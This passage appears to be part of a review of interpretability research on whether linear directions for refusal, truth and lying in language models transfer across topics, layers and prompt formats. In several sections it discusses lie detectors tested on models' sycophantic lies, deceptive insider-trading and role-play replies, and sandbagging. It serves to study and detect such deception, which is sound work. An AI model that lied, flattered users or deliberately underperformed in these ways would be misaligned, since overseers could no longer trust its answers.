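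Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared much the same two reasons, missing knowledge and harm, and found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. They used 213 sets of four prompts on a common topic. Each set had one prompt for each kind of refusal and a matched control for each of those prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real private person's. They kept a set only if all six models they tested refused both of the prompts meant to be refused and answered both controls.

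Several differences could explain the gap between 0.19 and 0.70 or more. Son and colleagues chose the layer where the two directions were most similar, while Itai and colleagues chose layers by how well steering worked. Sharing a template across both kinds of refusal removes confounds that would otherwise make the directions less similar. The behavioural filter also ensures both directions include the difference between actually refusing and answering. In the other study, the pairs differed in whether the model should abstain, and Qwen3-4B did not always do so. The models also differed, so the two studies cannot show how much each factor contributed.

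Even the directions with higher cosines were not interchangeable for reading. Son and colleagues trained a probe on each kind of refusal and tested it on the other. The safety probes classified 80–86% of knowledge prompts correctly, but the knowledge probes classified only 58–63% of safety prompts correctly, compared with 82–86% for probes trained on safety. Some of this loss could come from a shifted threshold, because the figures are accuracies. Son and colleagues also report that each direction's projection onto the pair's common direction has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, but this follows from the cosine and adds no new evidence. Even two perpendicular vectors would score 0.71.

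### What a low cosine does and does not prove

If two vectors are each reproducible, a low cosine between them proves that their stimulus sets differ systematically, but not that the vectors function differently. When Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors separately from the stories of their two generator models, the median cosine was about 0.87. Noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.99, so the choice of generator had changed the direction. Yet vectors from one generator's stories classified the other generator's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, at most 0.002 below that of vectors from the same generator as the stories being classified. Whether different directions also function differently is likewise a question for general and domain-specific truth directions, and for directions extracted with different question formats.

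Using both vectors for the same task in the target setting would settle the question, if the measure is fine enough to show differences that matter to the user. A refusal rate would be enough for a user who only wants the model to decline, but one who wants it to ask for clarification would also need to record the style of its responses.

### Building the stimulus set

The negative examples define the direction as much as the positive ones do. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that subtracting the average of many other emotions from calm gives a vector that largely tracks how pleasant an emotion is, because most of the others are unpleasant. Subtracting anxious examples instead isolates the contrast between calm and anxiety. The choice of negatives depends on what the concept will be contrasted with in the target setting.

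Positive and negative examples should also come from the same source and differ only in the concept. Itai and colleagues compared template-based directions with directions from separately collected datasets, using 64 pairs for each. The template-based directions changed abstention more in all three cases. However, they built the test prompts the same way as the template-based pairs, which gives those directions an advantage, so the size of the benefit on other prompts is uncertain.

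Matching the examples leaves some confounds in place, because changing the concept usually changes the wording. Scherbakov and colleagues checked for this in ten concept pairs by replacing the 30 most distinctive words on each side with generic nouns such as "thing" and "place", then extracting the directions again. Eight of the new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. For the pair about utilitarian choices, the cosine was only 0.78, which suggests that its direction depended more on particular words.

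If a confound usually accompanies the concept, as harm does refusal, the stimulus set needs examples of each without the other. For refusal, these are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. The set also needs examples of each form of the concept that the direction is supposed to cover. A direction derived only from harmful requests may not detect a model declining because it lacks information.

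Some concepts need more examples than others. Directions took more examples to stabilize when the two sides used similar words, and truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% of pairs in every model that Scherbakov and colleagues tested. A small pilot can help identify these concepts early. Across the 1,036 pairs, the AUROC of directions built from only eight examples per side, measured on held-out stories, had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how closely vectors from larger samples agreed.

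## Moving to new subjects and sentence forms: the case of truth

Researchers have tested transfer on truth more than on any other concept. True and false statements are easy to write and label in large numbers. Researchers can also change a statement's subject while keeping its form, or negate it while keeping its subject. In these tests, truth directions usually carry over to new subjects. Transfer to negated statements depends on the stimulus set and the layer. Transfer is often poor for harder tasks, such as counting or multi-step arithmetic.

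### From one subject to another

Marks and Tegmark built datasets of short, simple, uncontroversial statements. Each dataset has one topic and one template. The topics include which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and how two numbers compare. Each country appears about as often in the false city statements as in the true ones, so a probe could not succeed by treating every statement that ends in "China" as true.

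They trained probes on some datasets and tested them on others, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the difference of means with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels and searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. In the two larger models, all three methods transferred about equally well. For example, with each method, probes trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified over 95% of the translation statements correctly.

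A direction could do this by tracking how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations. Negation reverses the relationship, with correlations of −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. This reversal explains why probes for likely text were accurate on the affirmative translations but fell below chance on some other datasets. A direction that correctly classifies both affirmative and negated statements must therefore track more than probability.

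Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the affirmative ones, most of the gain in accuracy was on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though neither kind resembles most of the test statements. Opposites probably help because they cancel features that go with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other.

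The results for steering were less consistent. Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's activations at the end of each translation statement and measured how far its judgement moved from "false" to "true". On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from city statements scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13. Adding negated city statements raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.33. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the difference-of-means score from 0.71 to 0.26, although it had improved reading. The difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, perhaps because probability and truth are strongly correlated in these translations. Successful steering on one kind of statement is therefore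 weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

### The failure on negated statements

The concern about negation came from an earlier experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which rebuilt truth classifiers that Azaria and Mitchell had proposed that year. The classifiers were small nonlinear neural networks, so they did not define a single direction. They read the activations of LLaMA-30B in three late layers. When trained on six topics and tested on a seventh, they were 69% to 97% accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

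| Tested on | Trained on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, affirmative | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, affirmative, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Company statements | Other topics, affirmative | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Other topics, affirmative | 43–56% |
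| Negated company statements | All topics, affirmative, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the classifiers, with accuracy near 40%, did worse than guessing. Even training them on the affirmative version of every test statement, together with negations on another topic, raised accuracy only slightly above chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They listed candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Each of these fits the training labels about as well as truth does. Negated examples rule out the first, but the others are harder to rule out because researchers can only label statements whose truth they can establish. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge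 this limitation in their datasets.

Training probes without labels did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs of statements and their negations, but accuracy was only 50–57%. CCS requires a statement and its negation to get opposite scores, and the last-layer probe met this requirement by detecting the word "not". It gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

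### Two components of truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last token of statements on six topics, with an affirmative and a negated version of each. After subtracting the average activation of each dataset, they modelled what remained as

activation ≈ τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P

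where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction **t**_G points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-dependent direction **t**_P points from false to true in affirmative statements, but from true to false in negated ones.

Suppose the general component has length 1 and the polarity-dependent component is perpendicular to it and has length 2. A true affirmative statement is at (1, 2) and a false one at (−1, −2). The second coordinate has the opposite sign for negated statements, so a true one is at (1, −2) and a false one at (−1, 2). The difference of means on affirmative statements alone is proportional to (1, 2), and the table compares it with the general direction (1, 0).

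| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

The direction learned on affirmative statements ranks them perfectly but ranks negated statements in exactly the wrong order. More generally, if the general component has length *g* and the polarity-dependent component has length *p*, a true negated statement scores *g*² − *p*² along the affirmative direction. The direction therefore ranks negated statements correctly if *g* > *p*, can't separate true ones from false ones if *g* = *p*, and reverses the ranking if *g* < *p*.

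The same model can be used to estimate how many negated statements a stimulus set needs. If a share *q* of the statements is negated, and half of each form are true, the difference of means is proportional to **t**_G + (1 − 2*q*)**t**_P. In the example, a true negated statement then scores 8*q* − 3, which is positive only if more than 37.5% of the statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann used 550 negated company statements alongside about 16,000 affirmative statements, so about 3% were negated. At that share, the difference of means would still rank false negated statements above true ones. The calculation does not apply directly to their nonlinear classifiers, but it illustrates why a few negations may not be enough for a contrastive average. Logistic regression is less sensitive to the proportion, because it moves toward the direction with the widest gap, here (1, 0), even if few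 examples are negated.

The experiments fit the model well. Bürger and colleagues held out each topic in turn and estimated both components from the others. AUROC along **t**_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements about the held-out topic. AUROC along **t**_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A direction estimated from affirmative and negated statements also separated true from false for statements joined with "and" or "or" and for German translations. They found no third component of similar size when they added these forms to the analysis.

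Besides these two components, the model's activations contain features that correlate with truth in only one topic. When Bürger and colleagues removed both components from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false city statements, but it failed on other topics. They therefore balanced the number of statements from each topic in the training set. They describe truth as *at least* two-dimensional because other kinds of statement could reveal more components.

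The threshold did not always transfer with the direction. In one test on held-out city statements, **t**_G ranked every true statement above every false one, but the classifier built on it labelled about 200 false statements as true.

Bürger and colleagues compared other methods with their own classifier, which combines **t**_G with a threshold that depends on polarity. They also tested whether directions from simple statements could detect lies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The percentages are average accuracies.

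| Method | Held-out topics | Role-play replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General direction with polarity-dependent threshold | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Difference of means | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression did best on statements similar to its training data but much worse than the difference of means on the role-play replies. The sample of replies is small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths, and most of the lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. Only six replies were honest despite such a reason, too few to establish whether the directions detect lies or the incentive to lie. Researchers now train lie detectors on statements like those in the training data, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes one such detector among the eight linear probes it evaluates.

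### Why the layer matters

Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12, but the balance between the two components changes across layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic regression probes at every layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative city statements from layer 4 onward. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers, where the probes ranked both forms well.

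The sizes of the components account for this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent component explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general component about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general component was larger. If the components are perpendicular, these percentages are proportional to their squared lengths. The cosine between the affirmative and the negated truth directions is then

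(*g*² − *p*²) / (*g*² + *p*²)

which is about −0.6 at layer 7, as in the worked example, and 0 at layer 12. It becomes positive in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite for affirmative and negated statements. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and finally aligned. Increasing model size had a similar effect. The truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter one. They suggest that early layers and small models represent a feature such as close association between two words, while later layers and larger models represent something more abstract.

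Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure appears at one stage of the model's processing and is not a general property of truth directions. Their conclusion limits the claim that this structure is universal but does not weaken the evidence for a general truth direction, which becomes more prominent in later layers.

The result also makes it harder to choose a layer. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were farthest apart there, relative to the variation within each class. Both components contribute to that distance, so it does not show whether the general component dominates at a given layer. Neither does high accuracy on the source, which is nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. Someone who has only affirmative statements can negate them and use the negations to compare layers.

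Late layers do not guarantee transfer. The classifiers that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed at the last, fourth-last and eighth-last of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers. They used an older model, messier statements and nonlinear classifiers, and they read activations at the last word of each statement instead of at the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself more than the truth of the statement. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors caused the failure.

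### Harder tasks and explicit instructions

Changing a statement's topic can matter less than making the statement harder to verify. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements about cities and arithmetic. The easier city statements required one or two facts, while the harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. The arithmetic statements contained one, two or three operations.

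At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the easier city statements, although the two have little in common. But a probe trained on simple city statements did much worse on statements that require counting cities. Training on a harder source did not help much. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five, so its normalised transfer score is about 0.22. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country. With three or more it has to count, and even a probe trained on such lists does clearly worse than one trained and tested on two cities.

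Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes trained on one operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

These results combine two kinds of failure. For lists of five cities, a probe trained on those lists detects linear information about truth that the transferred probe misses. For the hardest arithmetic, the activations may contain little such information. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-step arithmetic reached only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so the models may have failed to work out whether these equations were correct. Harder statements were also longer, and the experiments cannot fully separate the effects of length and difficulty.

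Adding an instruction to judge the statement also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the easier city statements, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular to those from the statements alone. Probes trained without the instruction lost accuracy at some layers when the prompt included it.

When both the source and the target included an instruction, average AUROC on the easier city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-step arithmetic. It reached 0.96 for probes trained on two-step arithmetic, which had transferred poorly without an instruction. Transfer to counting remained poor with every instruction. In the Gemma models, the instructions mainly helped transfer from counting to simple facts, so the benefit also depends on the model.

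### Nearly perpendicular directions across tasks

Researchers have also studied whether activations can show if a model's own answer is correct, as opposed to whether a statement in the prompt is true. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes to predict answer correctness on seven question-answering datasets: three on general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), two on mathematics, and one each on reading comprehension and biology. The main experiments used last-layer activations from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the token that ends the answer. Other layers, token positions and models gave similar results.

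Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between different kinds of task. Most pairs of probe vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the vectors for TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well to each other, had one above 0.7. Across all pairs, vector similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59, explaining about a third of the variation in transfer.

Adding more tasks to the training set did not solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. A weighted sum of the six tasks' vectors also did worse, even with weights fitted to the seventh task, as did a nonlinear classifier. Stricter thresholds reduced false approvals but also rejected many more correct answers. On the held-out tasks, the ordinary threshold approved 34% of wrong answers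 and 52% of correct ones, and the most cautious calibration method reduced these to 9% and 24%.

These results indicate that a correctness probe trained on one of these tasks, or even on six, is unreliable on a different kind of task. They do not show that the directions are perpendicular, since a cosine of 0.4 is a substantial overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also do not rule out a shared direction. Logistic regression adjusts each vector to the irrelevant variation in its own dataset, so two probes can differ even if truth adds the same vector in both tasks.

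Two directions can each fail on the other's statements even when a single shared direction works for both. In the worked example, the affirmative direction (1, 2) and the negated direction (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, and each ranks the other's statements in reverse. The general direction (1, 0) ranks both kinds correctly. It would still do so if the two components were equally long, which would make the affirmative and negated directions perpendicular.

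Azizian and colleagues themselves found a single direction that worked across their tasks. A probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven task-specific probes, and adding the seven task-specific vectors together gave about the same result. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the vectors are nearly perpendicular, reasoning that overlapping vectors would interfere with each other. But adding vectors can also work when they share a component and their conflicting parts cancel, as when (1, 2) and (1, −2) sum to (2, 0).

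The joint probe's success does not prove that the tasks share a truth feature, either. A sum of seven unrelated directions could work just as well if the activations for each task varied little along the other six directions. Such a sum would fail on an eighth task, which fits the poor results on held-out tasks. But the tasks could also share a component that is too weak, compared with the task-specific ones, for a probe trained on six tasks to isolate. Other studies leave room for this possibility. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported better transfer when they trained on more than 40 datasets, and Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions range from general to domain-specific.

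## Predicting which datasets a direction will transfer to

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions range from general to specific. If so, a direction's accuracy on its source dataset is a poor guide to which other datasets it will work on. To test the proposal, they trained probes in one model on many kinds of truth and lying, then looked for a measure of the angle between two probes that predicts how well one will do on the other's data.

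They argue that transfer results prove less than earlier studies assumed. A probe can fail on other datasets even though a general direction exists, as with affirmative and negated statements. Successful transfer also does not rule out domain-specific directions alongside the general one.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lying

The datasets cover definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. For each of the first four, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements. It made statements false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or using a wrong name, so that negation alone would not identify the false ones. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing benchmark.

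To collect examples of sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user preferred the model's original answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched on 8.5% of the questions.

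Another dataset included an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements count as lies. Three older tests contained deceptive replies that models wrote about insider trading, during role-play, and while sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

The main probes were logistic regressions on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, using the average activation over the reply. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying and on lying under the inverted instruction. Transfer in the opposite direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the probe from the inverted instruction scored about 0.28 on ordinary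 truth.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe. So one direction can work across all these domains, even though most directions learned from a single domain don't. However, this probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success does not show that broad training would detect a new kind, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may not.

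### A cosine weighted by the target data

Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along a small number of directions (fewer than 100, according to Ying and colleagues). A probe's components along the other directions hardly affect its scores but count fully toward the cosine.

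Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each dimension by how much the target data vary along it:

MCS(**u**, **v**) = **u**ᵀΣ**v** / (√(**u**ᵀΣ**u**) · √(**v**ᵀΣ**v**))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose **u** = (1, 1) and **v** = (1, −1), whose ordinary cosine is 0. If the target's two coordinates vary independently with variances 9 and 1, the numerator is 9 − 1 = 8 and the denominator is √10 · √10 = 10, so the weighted cosine is 0.8. It is high because the directions differ only in the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first. Swapping the variances would change the value to −0.8, so the same two directions can be aligned on one dataset and opposed on another.

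The formula is also the correlation between the scores that **u** and **v** give to the target examples. Its numerator is the covariance between the two sets of scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared the source's probe with the target's. A linear fit to the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* reports R² values of 0.94 to 0.99 for the weighted cosine across three models, several layers, and tasks that include gender classification and standard language benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the ordinary cosine explained 6%. Low ordinary cosines like those between correctness probes for different tasks are therefore weak evidence that the probes detect unrelated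 features.

### Why the fit is so close

Much of this fit follows from the mathematics. When the target dataset's own probe separates the two classes almost perfectly, its scores nearly reproduce the labels, so the weighted cosine is close to the correlation between the transferred scores and the labels. AUROC also compares those scores with the labels, by measuring how well they rank one class above the other.

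Both quantities depend on *s*, the gap between the average scores of positives and negatives divided by the standard deviation within a class. For balanced classes with normally distributed scores, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* proves that

AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2) and MCS ≈ *s*/√(4 + *s*²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation holds when the target's own probe separates the classes very widely. The table shows how close the relationship then is to a straight line.

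| *s* | MCS | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

AUROC and the weighted cosine both level off as *s* grows, and the two bends nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other.

In the experiments behind the proof, the best linear classifier for each target put the two classes at least 22 standard deviations apart on the data used to fit it. A linear classifier can easily reach such distances when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because it can then fit almost any set of labels. The weighted cosine was therefore close to a correlation with the labels in one half of the target data, and it predicted the AUROC in the other half.

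Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation in *The Geometry of Lies*, using probes trained on different datasets of lies. The weighted cosine predicted transfer far better than the ordinary cosine (R² of 0.82 against 0.19), but the direct correlation between a probe's scores and the labels did better still (0.93). The result shows that transfer can be excellent even when the ordinary cosine is near zero. Given how well the direct correlation predicted transfer, though, an R² of 0.98 is not a discovery about how models represent truth.

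### What the prediction requires

Computing the weighted cosine requires activations from the target dataset and a reference direction for it. Finding that direction normally requires target labels, and anyone who has those can measure AUROC directly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* suggests finding the reference direction without labels, for instance by contrast-consistent search, but does not test this. If that method found a direction that tracks the word "not" instead of truth, as it did in the earlier test, the prediction would be wrong too.

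A weaker check is possible with unlabelled target text. The weighted cosine between two candidate directions shows whether they would score the target examples similarly. If their scores would differ, at most one of the directions can be very accurate on those examples. Agreement is less informative, because both directions may track the same confound.

R² on the truth datasets fell from 0.98 to 0.44 when the calculation used only the variance of each coordinate and ignored how coordinates vary together. It fell to 0.83 when the calculation used only the variation within each class, which leaves out the difference between the classes.

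The fit was also weaker for difference-of-means directions, with an R² of 0.79. The proof holds for any transferred direction, but only if the reference direction from the target dataset is close to the best linear classifier for that dataset, which a difference of means often is not. It is therefore better to compare a transferred difference-of-means direction with a probe trained on the target dataset than with the target's own difference of means.

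### Separating general directions from specific ones

Ying and colleagues used concept erasure to show that general and specific directions coexist. Concept erasure removes information about a concept from a model's activations, and its simplest version projects out one direction. If **v** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, each activation **x** is replaced with **x** − (**x** · **v**)**v**, so every example then scores 0 along **v**.

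Their procedure has two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, project out its direction, and train another probe on what remains. Repeating this gives several perpendicular directions, each of which works across the domains.
2. After removing those general directions, repeat the process separately within each domain. This gives directions specific to that domain.

They also removed directions shared by only some domains before starting the second stage. The general directions were accurate in every domain. Most of the domain-specific ones were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

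The general directions confirm that directions other than the joint probe also work across domains. The specific ones are harder to interpret. The procedure favours them because it first removes most of what the domains share. A direction that works only on fictional statements might represent fictional truth, or it might track some habit in how Gemini wrote false statements about fiction. Testing on held-out statements from the same dataset can't distinguish the two. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may contain such features. They also report the number of shared directions they removed inconsistently, as 14 in the main text and 21 or 22 in the appendix.

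To look for directions shared by some domains but not all, they used LEACE, which removes all linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one type of truth and retrained the probes on the other types. The new probes still classified their own domains almost perfectly, but each transferred well to some domains and failed on others. Which domains a probe failed on depended on both the erased type and the training type. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared information came from directions common to three to six domains, not from a single universal direction or strictly separate ones.

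### Which of these directions steer

The general direction did worse than most of the domain-specific ones in the earlier steering test, which used 1,024 factual questions. For each question, Ying and colleagues compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the 14 domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93.

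Most of the effect was on questions where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one. The useful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong answer's more.

For steering, the match between a direction's source and target may matter more than how specific the direction is. Many of the specific directions came from datasets of factual statements, which resemble the test questions, and the direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The comparison also includes only one general direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always occur together.

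### Sycophancy in base and chat models

Chat training seems to be partly responsible for the weak transfer to sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth in base models, which have only been through pretraining, and in the corresponding chat models. On sycophantic lying, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, compared with 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The weighted cosine between the truth and sycophancy probes was also higher in the base models.

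Two Qwen models showed the same difference, but only when Ying and colleagues trained the probes with stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights.

They suggest that this change in geometry could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows that the geometry differs after chat training, but not that the difference causes sycophancy. Even 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector, so detecting sycophantic lies in either kind of model would require examples of them.

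### A test with role-play questions

Al Zami and colleagues tested whether pooled training and the weighted cosine also work for contrastive averages. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions in deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and in honest ones, such as a fact checker, and kept the replies that another model judged fully in role. They then subtracted the average activation for 13 honest roles from the average for 12 deceptive ones.

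The resulting direction, which was made without any labelled lies, had an average AUROC of 0.899 on five datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by language models. A logistic regression probe at the same layer, trained on statements paired with honest and dishonest instructions, averaged 0.778.

The first version used 30 questions, all asking for workplace advice. Al Zami and colleagues then expanded the set to 150 questions in ten families and extracted a direction from each family. The table gives the average AUROC on the same five datasets.

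| Role-play questions | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Original questions about knowledge | 0.911 |
| Denial of knowledge | 0.907 |
| New questions in the original form | 0.905 |
| False assertion | 0.889 |
| **All 150 questions pooled** | **0.881** |
| Original questions about sycophancy | 0.874 |
| Original questions about disclosure | 0.872 |
| Evasion | 0.859 |
| Equivocation | 0.810 |
| Omission | 0.800 |
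| Sincere ignorance | 0.771 |

The pooled direction did worse than the best family by 0.030 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.039). This differs from Ying and colleagues' result, but their joint probe had labelled examples from every target, whereas the role-play questions included none from the five datasets. Logistic regression can also give little weight to unhelpful training data, while a plain average weights every question equally.

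Only the results on the test datasets showed which family was best. Someone choosing a family in advance could easily have done worse than the pooled direction, since it beat six of the ten families and the average across families was 0.860. Pooling was therefore a reasonable choice without target labels, although adding varied questions helped no more than adding more of the original kind.

Pooling lowered AUROC most on a dataset in which the model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. AUROC there was 0.134 lower with all 150 questions than with the original 30. Most of the drop came from questions that an honest role truthfully answers with "I don't know". These answers put denials of knowledge on the honest side of the contrast, which makes a denial a weaker sign of lying.

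That explanation also casts doubt on the original direction's high score of 0.912 on this dataset. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies with the exact sentence "I do not know the answer", whether true or false, the direction's AUROC fell to 0.721, while the top 2.5% of random directions reached at least 0.733. A high weighted cosine would not reveal this problem, because the target's own probe can also rely on wording.

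Across the ten families and five datasets, the weighted cosine again predicted transfer better than the ordinary cosine, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41. The fit was much looser than for truth probes, where R² was 0.98. One likely reason is that only about 6% of the examples in two of the datasets are lies, and the slope relating AUROC to the weighted cosine is steeper when the classes are unbalanced.

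The role-play method worked better in some models than in others. The direction was extracted separately in each model, and it averaged 0.900 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.762 in Mistral-Small-3.1, but only 0.441 in Qwen2.5-72B. Because Qwen had often failed to stay in role, Al Zami and colleagues changed the instructions, which raised the share of replies fully in role from 28% to 69%. The direction still transferred worse than probes trained on single datasets of lies.

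## Changing the prompt format

A developer can put the same question to a model in different formats by changing the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message), rewording the template around the question, or asking for a written answer instead of a lettered choice. A direction that represented only the concept would work equally well in every format. Most experiments on format test steering with averaged activations, while the main experiment on reading concepts uses trained probes.

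### Instructions for and against the behaviour

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested how well vectors for 40 behaviours transferred between prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They extracted the vectors at the answer letter of two-option questions and compared the vectors' steerability (the slope of the model's preference for the answer matching the behaviour, plotted against steering strength).

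To change the setting, they kept the questions and added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as a statement that humans were, or were not, watching the model. They tested four shifts.

| Prompt used for extraction | Prompt used for steering |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | User message encourages the behaviour |
| Neutral | User message discourages it |
| System prompt encourages it | User message discourages it |
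| System prompt discourages it | User message encourages it |

Behaviours that steered well before the shift usually steered well after it, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Average steerability still fell, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't capture this drop because it compares only the order of the behaviours.

Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is inconvenient because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show. The rank correlation between relative steerability and the gap in unsteered behaviour was only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The gap correlated more strongly with the cosine between the vectors extracted under the two prompts (−0.63 and −0.86).

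### Biases from the answer letters

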